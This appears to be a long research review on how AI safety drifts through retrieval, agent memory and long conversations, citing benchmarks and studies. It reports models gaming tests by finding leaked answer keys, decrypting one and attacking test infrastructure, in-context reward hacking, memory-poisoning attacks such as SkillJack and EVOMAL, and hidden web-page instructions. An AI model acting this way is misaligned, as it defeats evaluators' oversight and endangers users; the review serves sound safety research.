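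Two studies from 2026 varied the documents more systematically. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They chose the documents themselves, so the quality of the retriever did not affect the results. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer specified in the benchmark.

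| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Random documents made every model safer, so a longer context alone does not explain the problem. In many of these safe answers, the model stated only that the documents did not contain the information, and such answers can disappear when the collection changes. Ministral gave the harmful answer to 0.9% of the questions with random documents and to 90.7% of the same questions when the answer was available.

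Three automated judges also rated whether each response was harmful. Documents on the same topic but without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only for Qwen. Phi's rate rose slightly, and the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so its additional harmful responses may have contained little correct information, or correct information that the benchmark didn't measure.

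Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a more general effect. They gave eight open-weight models 320 harmful requests, each with a link to a real web page and an instruction to use it. ASR rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average score was:

- 1.80 with no page
- 1.72 with a page on an unrelated topic
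- 2.25 with a relevant page that opposed the harmful act, such as a safety warning
- 2.91 with a relevant page that supported the act

The pages with warnings raised the score in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page brings out harmful knowledge the model already has. As evidence, they found that the harmful details were often missing from the page and that masking topic-specific words restored refusals. Pages that differ in stance also differ in length, source and wording, so the comparison between warnings and supportive pages is less certain than the one between relevant and unrelated pages.

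They requested many kinds of help, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for particular facts. That could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about harmless documents. A model that lacks a particular fact can't supply it even if it doesn't refuse, but it can often write a threat or a fraudulent email from general knowledge.

The way a page reaches the model also matters. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) attributes lower refusal rates in agents to the descriptions of the tools they can use. Nawal and colleagues found an average of 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself and 2.47 when the page was pasted into the prompt without a tool. Tools therefore seem to add to the text's effect but aren't necessary for it. The average fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request.

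The effect is smaller in some commercial models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the average by less than 0.1 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points in two Gemini models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the effect sizes may be different in those models.

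An ordinary refusal benchmark can't show how safe a new model is with retrieval, since it leaves out the documents. It may not even rank models correctly for that use. Of the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe when the documents included the answer or covered the same topic.

### Test answers found online

Retrieval can also distort a capability test, because an agent that searches the web may find the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, examined three agents from the search company Perplexity on public benchmarks. One was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In some logs, an agent replaced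 its own answer with the one it had found.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the affected questions, or roughly half a percentage point over the whole benchmark. This matters little for most decisions, though it can change the order of closely ranked models. The true effect could be larger, because the check recognized only Hugging Face copies with the benchmark's name in their address. Limiting the search to pages published before the benchmark also lowered scores, but part of that drop may come from losing legitimate information on later pages.

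Searches are more likely to turn up answers to older benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found the text of the correct answer in the results for 25.3%. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the research agent Tongyi on six medical benchmarks. The agent retrieved explicit answers to 24% of the questions in one of them, the medical exam benchmark MedMCQA.

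Web search raised Tongyi's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. With search, it correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and 85% of the others. The leaks added about 2 points to its score if it would otherwise have done as well on those questions as on the rest, or about 5 points if it would only have matched its accuracy without search.

The paper reports inflation of up to 4% on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but this figure is probably too high. It matches the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the subset where the search results showed no sign of a benchmark (20.8%). That subset may have been harder. Tongyi retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

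Finding an answer doesn't always raise a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so finding those answers could have corrected at most a few mistakes.

Developers have started to correct for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a list of blocked websites and a second model that reviews every transcript from Humanity's Last Exam for signs of leaked answers. People check the flagged transcripts, and confirmed cases count as wrong. After improving its detection, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on the exam from 53.1% to 53.0%.

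It also found 11 leaks among the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a test of web research. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes one case, in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24, so rerunning the questions gives a fairer correction.

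Models also find answers online during tests of dangerous capabilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In at least 0.3% of the logs, the model had succeeded by finding a solution online. CAISI identified three such cases with GPT-5 and one with o3. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Britain's AI Security Institute found disallowed shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. Those figures include shortcuts other than finding solutions online, such as guessing solutions and attacking the test's infrastructure.

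A model that finds a published solution online looks better at finding new security flaws than it is. Switching off web access would lead evaluators to underestimate the model, since a real attacker can search for techniques and for published flaws that nobody has fixed. Evaluators can avoid both errors by writing new challenges, keeping the solutions private and leaving general web access on.

### What removing a document fixes

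Barez's argument that retrieval is easier to correct than weight updates is strongest when a particular document supplies the harmful content. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, replacing the documents that contained the answer with others on the same topic reduced Ministral's rate of harmful answers from 90.7% to 18.8%, and the other models' rates also fell steeply.

Removing harmful documents would have achieved much less in An and colleagues' experiment. If retrieval had returned only harmless documents for every question, and Llama 3 8B had given unsafe answers at its usual rate for such documents, its overall rate of unsafe answers would have fallen from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without retrieval. The two results are compatible because every question in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's first condition came with a harmful document, while only about one in twenty did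 in An and colleagues' experiment. Deleting documents can't prevent unsafe answers that draw on the model's own knowledge.

The operator also has to find the harmful documents. An automated filter that Nawal and colleagues tested flagged only 39% of their pages that most directly supported a harmful act. It also flagged 19% of the pages that most strongly opposed one, so deleting everything it flagged would remove some safety warnings. An operator can block a web page but can't delete it, and copies may remain elsewhere. Han and colleagues found that people had re-uploaded benchmark data without the marker text that helps developers recognize and exclude it.

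Filtering the answers catches harm from either source. In Nawal and colleagues' test, a filter on the model's output reduced the attack success rate (ASR) with retrieval from 47.1% to 5.1%, close to the 3.6% that remained without retrieval. But the filter's false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, which would be hard to accept in an ordinary assistant.

Deleting a document changes the system again, because the next-ranked document moves into the context, so the operator should repeat the relevant tests. An operator who keeps dated copies of the collection can return to the system that the evaluators measured by restoring the tested copy and using the same model and retriever. Deleting a document doesn't remove anything an agent has already copied from it into its notes.

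## Agents that store what they learned from ordinary tasks

An agent copies material into notes so that it can do better on later tasks. Many research agents, and some that people run on their own computers, build up a memory in this way. The loop has five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and keeps a record of its actions.
2. It judges whether the attempt succeeded, or a user or test program tells it.
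3. It condenses the record into a short lesson or procedure and saves that in its memory.
4. When the next task arrives, a retriever picks the most similar stored items and adds them to the prompt.
5. The agent attempts the new task with these items in its context, then writes to memory again.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. In the notation of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, the agent's output is

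y = π_θ([x; M(x)]),

where x is the task, M(x) is the set of items retrieved for it, and π_θ is the model with fixed weights θ.

In one prompt from the study, an agent that plans household chores is told to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. Its memory supplies three lessons from earlier chores: concentrate on the objects the task needs, find the target object before acting on it, and don't worry about extra steps if the main ones work. The lessons are sensible and mention nothing harmful, but all three are about getting a task done. An agent that has only done harmless work has had no reason to store a lesson about refusing. Zhao and colleagues argue that such memories therefore make the agent more likely to act, even when it should decline.

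### A coding agent after three rounds of software repair

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software-repair problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for malicious code, first with an empty memory and then with the strategies in its context.

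With the empty memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and had an ASR of 0.6%. With the strategies, it refused 54.4% and had an ASR of 20.6%. The remaining 25% of responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so many were probably failed attempts. The ASR therefore understates how much more willing the agent became to help. A more skilled model might have turned some of those attempts into working code.

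The requests were the same in both tests, so input shift is zero and the whole 20-point rise comes from the memory. A developer with a release limit of 5% would have approved the agent with an empty memory and rejected it after three rounds of ordinary work.

Shao and colleagues also told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. This lowered the attack success rate to 13.1% and raised refusals to 66.9%. Part of the effect may therefore come from the agent treating old strategies as instructions. But comparing an empty memory with a full one can't show whether the strategies themselves mattered or whether any text of that length would have had the same effect.

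### Harmless tasks and seven models

Zhao and colleagues ran a broader experiment with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All the memories came from harmless tasks, either on working copies of websites such as shops and forums or in a simulated household. The safety tests used 100 harmful browser tasks from the BrowserART benchmark, 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench.

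The researchers tested two kinds of memory. The first, Agent Workflow Memory, extracts procedures from a fixed collection of tasks and then stops changing. ASR rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Any one of the smallest rises could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every combination.

An agent with this kind of memory is a frozen system, like a model that retrieves from a fixed document collection, so an ordinary test is enough if the evaluator loads the memory first.

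The second kind of memory, ReasoningBank, keeps growing during use. The agent assesses its own attempts and stores lessons from successes and failures, so it can adapt to a stream of tasks without human judgment. ASR also rose with this memory.

### Lessons or just a longer prompt

Retrieved lessons lengthen the prompt, and long prompts can change a model's behavior whatever they contain. To separate the effect of length from that of the lessons' content, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same average amount. The table shows ASR for the five models they tested this way.

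| Model | Browser: no memory | Browser: memory | Browser: longer instructions | Household: no memory | Household: memory | Household: longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
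| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The longer instructions changed each rate by at most about 3 points, while memory raised most of them by much more. Qwen3-235B's household result is the weakest, since memory raised its ASR by only 2.6 points and the longer instructions lowered it by the same amount.

This is good evidence that the content of the lessons matters, but the control has a flaw. GPT-4o wrote the additional instructions and added constraints as well as descriptive detail. Constraints might make an agent more careful, which could hide a harmful effect of length. Stored text of equal length on unrelated subjects would have been a cleaner comparison. The retrieval experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser offers some support for the conclusion that content matters, because random documents made all five of their models safer.

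Two other results from Zhao and colleagues are less decisive. Retrieving more lessons at a time raised ASR further, and household agents that retrieved seven or nine did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three. But more lessons also make the prompt longer, so this result fits both explanations. The researchers also traced how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of three Qwen models. In the later layers, the lessons kept their influence while the additional instructions lost theirs. This shows that the models use the lessons, but not that the lessons cause the harmful behavior.

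Reading individual cases reveals more about the cause. Three annotators examined responses that had been safe without memory and became unsafe with it, and assigned each a main cause:

- A stored action was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting a flame.
- The memory supplied a general routine, such as opening a container and placing something inside.
- The memory showed the agent how to format its answer, which allowed it to complete a task it had previously failed.

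Formatting accounted for 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't produce a valid plan, so part of the rise in ASR comes from greater competence rather than a weaker tendency to refuse. The danger to a user is the same, but more refusal training would have been the wrong response to the low initial rate, which didn't come from refusals.

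### How the effect develops over time

With the growing memory, Zhao and colleagues measured ASR every 20 steps in the household tasks and every 10 steps in the web tasks. ASR rose sharply, then leveled off, and no model returned to its original rate. An evaluator could therefore detect most of this effect with a fairly small memory. Long streams mattered much more for the image classifiers that Press and colleagues tested.

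The longest run tested Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps. Its ASR on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but 3 points is a small change over so many tasks. The fixed memory, built from 812 tasks on the same websites, raised the same model's ASR by almost as much, from 51.8% to 54.2%. One run of one model is not enough to tell whether ASR would keep rising over months of use.

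The task streams were also simpler than real use. The regular web runs drew on only 106 tasks, all on a copy of the forum site Reddit. In the household runs, the harmless and hazardous tasks came from the same benchmark, so the retrieved lessons may have been unusually relevant to the harmful requests. This overlap can't fully explain the rise in ASR, because ASR also rose in the web runs, where the memories and safety tests came from different benchmarks. But the results don't show how much memories of unrelated tasks, such as booking travel, would affect an agent's response to a request for malware.

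### Service agents and good ratings

Stored experience can also teach an agent the wrong goal. Suppose a customer-service agent has stored several cases in which it gave a refund and the customer left a high rating. The next customer only asks when a parcel will arrive, but the agent offers a refund. A test of whether the agent refuses harmful requests would miss this problem, because the customer didn't ask for anything harmful.

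Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and feedback, then a new request. In one, a medical agent whose history favored reassurance told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Averaged over the models, 71.8% of the responses were unsafe, meaning they followed the successful pattern against the interests of the user or the business. No responses were unsafe without the histories. The reminder that memories are only for reference reduced the average to 51.4%.

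Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the same kind of test on 11 newer models. Their test isn't an independent replication, because both teams worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, shared several members and used the same memory software and automated judge. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models.

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
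|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Memory can't explain all the unsafe sales responses, because almost half the responses were unsafe even without it. This conflicts with the earlier finding of no unsafe responses without memory, perhaps because the models were different. The results for service and medicine are much clearer.

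The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses in every service case and in none of the finance cases. The reminder reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe response rate in sales from 100% to zero but left its rate in service at 100%. For Kimi K2, the reminder raised the rate in sales from 80% to 100%. All the rates are multiples of 10, which suggests ten cases per scenario, so a change of 10 or 20 points would be only one or two cases.

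Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any scenario, with or without memory. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, memory raised the same model's ASR on all three benchmarks. On the household tasks, the fixed memory raised it from 30.1% to 39.0%. The two groups may have run the model with different settings. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume a model that ignores misleading ratings will also keep refusing harmful requests as its memory fills.

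The hand-written histories show that a model can learn a bad shortcut, but not how often ordinary customers would teach it one. Shao and colleagues came closer to answering that by simulating 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and testing the agent with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

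This was a single run with few test requests, so the number 60 has no general meaning. The suddenness of the failure matters more, because a test of the first 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong. A second copy of the agent might have met its first unreasonable customer in round 5 or never. An evaluator would therefore learn more about this kind of failure from several separate streams than from a single long one.

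The rating experiments also differ from the household ones in that their inputs are labeled, since a rating is a human judgment. An operator could reduce the problem by improving the ratings, for example by having a supervisor check refunds before the agent learns from them. Better ratings wouldn't help an agent that became less safe by storing accurate lessons from harmless chores.

### Stored tools and procedures

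Some agents also save programs they write during a task. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, of which only the second was sensitive. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive with a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these cases the saved tool had a security flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

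Liu and colleagues found rates of 24% to 56% in 11 models and report that the rate was zero before the agents could store tools. That comparison is not very informative, because the measure counts only failures in which the agent reuses a stored tool. A better baseline would be how often an agent writes equally unsafe code when it does the second task from scratch.

An agent can become less safe even if it stores only a better way of working. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a program that spent 20 rounds improving how a model solved harmless coding problems and arrived at a procedure that writes three solutions and combines them into a final answer. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which is sensible for ordinary code but favors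 a working attack over a harmless imitation of one. A check of the stored procedure for harmful content would have found none.

### Memories that keep an agent safe

If memories of completed tasks make an agent more willing to act, memories of refusals might do the opposite. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding 50 harmful tasks to the stream and controlling what the agent stored about them. When it stored only successful completions of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate kept rising. When it stored refusals, alone or with completions, most of the rise disappeared.

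Along with the refusals, the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. They measured task success, which would also fall if the additional memories made the agent worse at its work. Counting refusals of harmless tasks would distinguish the two explanations.

The same result suggests that many harmful test requests in a row could fill an agent's memory with refusals and lower the measured ASR, much as training on harmful prompts lowered it for most of Khattar and colleagues' models. Evaluators can avoid this by first filling the memory through something like ordinary use, then keeping it fixed during the safety test.

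Liu and colleagues found a case in which agents became slightly safer because of memory they wrote themselves. They used OpenClaw, a free personal agent that runs on the user's computer, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can edit files and operate a browser. Its basic instructions are in a file called SOUL, which the agent can rewrite. For 48 hours, OpenClaw agents read and posted on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and some changed their SOUL files in response.

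The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents running on four different models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the site's content, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness.

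This is limited evidence that accumulated memory does not always reduce safety. All four models used the same file, so the experiment tested only one agent's memory. It measured resistance to hidden instructions, not refusal of harmful requests. Reading security advice is also not an ordinary task, and 48 hours on a cooking site might have had no such benefit.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, discusses several other memory designs that have reduced particular kinds of harm. It describes how an agent may remember a statement but forget whether its source had authority to give instructions. In the benchmark AuthMem-Bench, attaching authority labels to stored items cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases. Unlike stored refusals, the labels did not visibly reduce success on authorized tasks, which was 39.7%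 before and 40.0% after. However, they address only the misuse of sources that lack authority, so a true lesson from a permitted task would pass the check.

True facts about a user can also make a harmful request seem legitimate. The survey cites PS-Bench, in which a model checks before answering whether personal context is making a harmful request look acceptable. This check reduced GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate by about 27% on average. Another benchmark, PerMemSafe, covers the opposite case, where an answer safe for most people is unsafe for a particular user. An agent that has stored a user's nut allergy can avoid a dangerous recipe that an agent without memory would recommend. Switching memory off for a safety test would hide this benefit along with the harms.

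Chen and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues as evidence that harmless experience can reduce safety, but they treat a decline in any particular agent as something to test for rather than assume. The existing results support testing because, although memory raised ASR in every model Zhao and colleagues tested, the increase ranged from 2 to 16 points, and what the agent stored could prevent most of it. All the models in these experiments date from before February 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

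### Clearing what an agent has learned

Emptying one memory store doesn't fully reset an agent that saves what it learns in several places. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents kept material from Moltbook in their context, new text files, logs, changes to Python code, the SOUL file and files describing skills. If an evaluator restored only the SOUL file before each test, the agent would still have access to what it had saved elsewhere during earlier tests.

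Deleting only the harmful memories may not be enough either, because the agent may have already turned them into a reusable skill. The survey describes SkillJack, an attack that plants poisoned task records for an agent to convert in this way. When the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks still worked because the skill remained. An ordinary bad lesson could survive the same way, though the experiment tested only deliberate attacks.

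A deleted skill's behavior can also persist in new skills if the agent has imitated it. In the EVOMAL attack, researchers planted eight malicious skills in an agent's library and later removed them. By the fifth round, agents running on Qwen3 were still writing and storing skills with the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks, and those on Gemma 4 in 29.4%. Agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal immediately. All four would pass a check that the original files are gone, so the operator has to give the agent more tasks and examine what it writes.

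## Long conversations that change a model's behavior

A model with fixed weights, no notes and no search tool can still change its behavior during a conversation, because each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The original ChatGPT could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, or about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a long chat. Some current models accept more than a million tokens, enough to hold weeks of messages.

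In *in-context learning*, a model adjusts its answers to patterns in the earlier text of a conversation. If a user has spent an hour discussing a sailing trip, the model will probably take a question about sheets to be about ropes. The effect ends with the session, unless the product saves information between sessions.

### Learning from questions without answers

Developers often use in-context learning by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, showed that it can also work when nobody supplies the solutions. Their method has three steps:

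1. The model answers every question in a set separately.
2. For each question, a program picks other questions from the set at random and places them in the prompt, together with the model's own answers to them.
3. The model answers the question again with these examples in its context. The new answers replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of answering each question alone and of using examples with correct answers.

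| Model and test | Each question alone | Model's own answers as examples | Correct answers as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 13 language tests | 60.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, school math (GSM8K) | 52.2% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 37.3% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o, photographs in 100 classes | 76.1% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

On the school math problems, the model's own answers worked slightly better as examples than the correct ones. The gain therefore can't have depended on correct answers, and probably came from seeing what a worked solution looks like. On MMLU-Pro, even correct examples hardly helped the same model, and its own answers made it slightly worse.

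This loop can also reinforce mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues note that a model becomes very likely to repeat an answer if every example in its context has that answer. A chatbot's earlier replies also stay in its context, so one bad reply can make another more likely.

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described a related problem they called in-context reward hacking. In one of their examples, a model writes Twitter posts to attract attention and, with its previous posts in its context, makes the next ones more controversial. This increases engagement but also toxicity. They argued that tests on fixed sets of prompts miss this problem because they leave out the feedback from one output to the next.

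### OpenAI's statement and what followed

The best-known acknowledgment that long conversations can weaken safety training is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

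OpenAI attributed the timing to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, without naming any. A wrongful-death lawsuit by Maria and Matt Raine of California was in the news at the time. They allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

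A week after the statement, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the new version with the August one on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health, from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent.

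These are large improvements, but the scores are grouped by type of content, so they don't show whether answers still get worse as a conversation grows. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a figure closer to the original problem. OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reports results for scenarios in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI says that after further training, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the second would leave far fewer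 failures.

The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

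### Real conversations replayed at different lengths

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of conversation length using transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these conversations were "delusional spirals", in which a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other.

The researchers cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages. At each user message in a window, they gave the model under test the original conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They never added that reply to the transcript, so every model received the same history. Another language model then judged the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, professing love for the user or discouraging self-harm.

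For GPT-5.4, they also added up to 400 of the messages that came before each window. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts when no messages were added, and in 41.1% when 350 were added. In the main test, which used short windows, the judge found no replies from GPT-5.4 that helped a user self-harm.

Longer histories contain more bad replies to imitate, so Moore and colleagues estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of the chatbot's earlier behavior. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, raised the rate of declared affection or closeness by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm.

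The 11-point rise is less certain than it looks. The self-harm windows came from only six people. The 30.0% figure covers all of them, while the 41.1% figure covers only those with 350 earlier messages available, and the people who talked longest may have been the hardest to answer well. The judge's verdicts matched human verdicts about 78% of the time.

Most of the identifiable replies in the transcripts also came from GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 might have steered conversations with the same users differently and never reached such a point. The test left out system features such as memory, which could make a deployed chatbot behave worse or better.

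### Models that become safer

A long conversation also gives a model more evidence that something is wrong. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a conversation history in which a researcher played a user who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. The models answered the same 12 worrying messages, including one about stopping psychiatric medication, after 0, 50 and 116 turns of this history. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behavior and for safe behavior.

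GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Risk also rose clearly for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead scored higher for safety as the history grew. They often used the established relationship to help the user, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies before challenging the user's delusion.

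Each model gave only one reply for each combination of message and history length, and all the models saw the same invented conversation. Even so, the opposite trends show that longer conversations do not always make models less safe.

GPT-5.2 improved and GPT-5.4 declined, perhaps more because the tests started at different points than because the models differ. Nicholls and colleagues started with a single message, which may have given little sign of a crisis, and then added the evidence. Moore and colleagues started with windows of up to 20 messages, which may already have contained the warning signs, so adding hundreds of older messages could have diluted them. Testing one model at many lengths, starting from the first message, would show whether safety first rises and then falls.

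In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in a single conversation with each model. The messages came from a simulated user whose mildly odd experiences developed into psychotic ideas. Trained raters noted when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental-health problem.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the problem on day 3, and four of the 15 models had recognized it by day 10. Seven more did so between days 14 and 26. The two Gemini 2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A ten-message test would not have distinguished the seven slower models from the four that never recognized the problem.

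Recognition didn't always lead to protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the situation as clinical from day 21 but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models suggested a break on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. An evaluator who scored only recognition, or only the final reply, would miss these differences.

### Opinions that change with discussion and reading

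Conversations can also change a model's positions when nobody is in distress. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a possibly harmful request for ten rounds. In other tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research online.

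GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of the debates and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases when the other model used facts to persuade it. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't measure a loss of safety. For the harmful requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases in which one model would comply and the other would refuse. Claude often persuaded its partner that a request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably toward refusing.

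The changes were smaller after reading and research, which involve no opponent. After reading, models changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS 120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their answers to political questions. After research, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8%. Some of the smallest changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

The models' actions didn't always change with their stated opinions. Geng and colleagues also gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a political position. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of these choices. In the persuasion task, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent's stated views alone to detect changes in its actions.

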